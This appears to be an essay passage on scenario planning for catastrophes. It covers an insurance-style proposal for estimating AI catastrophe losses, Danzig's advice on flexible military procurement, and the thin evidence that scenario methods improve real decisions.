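Nobody can forecast a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one group of people imagine AI catastrophes and another quantify them. The paper bases this approach on an American terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. The programme's 2024 request describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, hour and wind direction.

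For AI, an agency would describe a catastrophe as a chain of events, including the decisions that could have prevented it. Insurance underwriters would estimate how often such a catastrophe might happen and how much it would cost, and would revise their estimates as real incidents occurred. The agency would combine and publish the estimates, then write the next scenario.

The basic sum is simple. If underwriters expect a catastrophe once in 200 years and put the loss at £40 billion, the expected loss is

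£40 billion / 200 = £200 million a year

An analyst who looks only at past events will usually leave this out. If there is a 25% chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway, the estimate is on average too low by 75% of £200 million, or £150 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues extend this to many kinds of catastrophe at once, and conclude that organised speculation helps most at the start, before other people have had the same ideas.

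Carpenter and colleagues' calculations, however, assume that the underwriters' mistakes cancel out on average, making the estimate less precise but not biased. The experiments on imagination give a reason to doubt this, because people who have just read a detailed story tend to find it more likely, and the underwriters have no real disasters against which to correct their estimates. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to be independent of each other, which should help, but the underwriters still have to read the story, and that alone could raise their estimates.

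Adding up losses across stories can also mislead. If two stories describe overlapping events, the total counts the overlap twice, much as Tetlock's experts gave Canada's possible futures probabilities that summed to 158%. The proposal deliberately leaves out gradual harm, so it would not cover a slow rise in unemployment. An agency that has priced a hundred catastrophes may also come to believe that it has thought of everything, a danger the paper acknowledges. The paper supports its design with a mathematical argument, but the design has yet to be tested in practice.

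### Preparing to be surprised

Richard Danzig, the former defence official who helped Richard Preston with *The Cobra Event*, doubts that better methods of choosing scenarios will ever be enough. He thinks it is good practice to plan for a range of scenarios, but he expects long-term predictions to keep failing and wants the armed forces to "prepare to be unprepared".

Danzig starts with the American army's armoured vehicles, which engineers designed for a war against the Soviet Union but soldiers drove in Iraq. Roadside bombs caused between 50% and 80% of American deaths there from mid-2005 to early 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on requests for better-protected vehicles until late 2007. Soldiers would have been better protected if planners had predicted the threat in 1985, or if the Pentagon had bought those vehicles more quickly in 2005.

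He therefore recommends buying faster and delaying some choices, such as software, as long as possible. He also wants factories that can switch products, equipment that users can adapt, more things built to last only a short time, and competition between different designs. He reports that one military research programme had shown that it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks, without having to predict the virus in advance.

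Applied to the earlier example, Danzig's approach adds the option of keeping the money and buying the right preparation once the scenario is clear. That preparation will arrive late, so it will avoid less of the loss. The table again assumes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the figures for losses avoided are invented.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Expected value | Worst regret |
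|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy X now | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Buy Z now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, and buy quickly | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Wait, and buy slowly | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 6 |

An agency that can buy quickly does better on both measures by waiting, but a slow one that waits does worse than if it had bought Z at the start. So before adopting Danzig's advice, an agency should find out how long its last urgent purchase took.

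The advice suits a war that lasts for years better than an attack that lasts a weekend, which leaves no time to buy anything. It wouldn't have given Fukushima a sea wall either. Even in Danzig's own example, speed may not have been the main difficulty, because an army with a faster purchasing system could still have declined to use it. He cites a study that attributes the delay to military leaders, who resisted the new vehicles because they were useful only in a kind of war the leaders hoped would soon be over.

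Adaptable equipment usually costs more, and funding competing designs means paying for some that won't be chosen. Danzig accepts these costs and argues that efficiency is worth little when it is measured against a wrong prediction. The Hoover Institution has since proposed a similar mix for technological surprises, with governments trying to anticipate more of them and to make society better able to cope with the rest.

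### Has any method improved real outcomes?

No study has shown that one of these methods leaves institutions better off in real emergencies than another. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 ways to create scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) reports that most of the literature simply asserts that scenario planning works. The European Environment Agency said it reviewed 52 pieces of research because a shortage of studies had left planners with little guidance on how to make scenarios more useful. It warned that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if the right people don't support them.

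Results are a poor guide to the quality of a choice. An agency that buys X when scenario 1 has a 60% chance has made the best choice on expected value, but 40% of the time it will get no benefit from it. Comparing many organisations would average out the luck, but organisations also differ in other ways. For example, Phadnis and colleagues mention a study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and made more money, but successful companies may simply have more time for scenarios.

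Experiments can show whether a method changes people's choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool with either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the group with scenarios more often chose a strategy that did well across the whole range of possible futures. They seem to have paid more attention to the worst futures. Whether their choices were better depends on how likely those futures are, as with Z. The fishery was also invented, so a bad choice had no real consequences.

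Researchers aren't sure why scenarios would work. Schoemaker proposed that vivid stories offset overconfidence, but Derbyshire and colleagues did not find this effect in their own experiment, and they report that Phadnis and colleagues did not find it either. They add that no experiment on scenario planning has used both a random sample of the people who do such planning and random assignment to groups. It is hard to give half of a company's managers a scenario exercise and keep them from discussing it with the other half.

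Local emergency teams might be easier to separate. Researchers could recruit forty teams from different towns and randomly assign half to choose their exercises with a two-by-two grid and half to sample combinations of declared factors, with the same budget. A year later, every team would face a surprise simulated crisis written by people who knew nothing about either set of exercises. The Delft researchers tested their pilots in much the same way. With twenty teams in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were large (a d of about 0.9), and it would still measure performance in an exercise rather than a real crisis.
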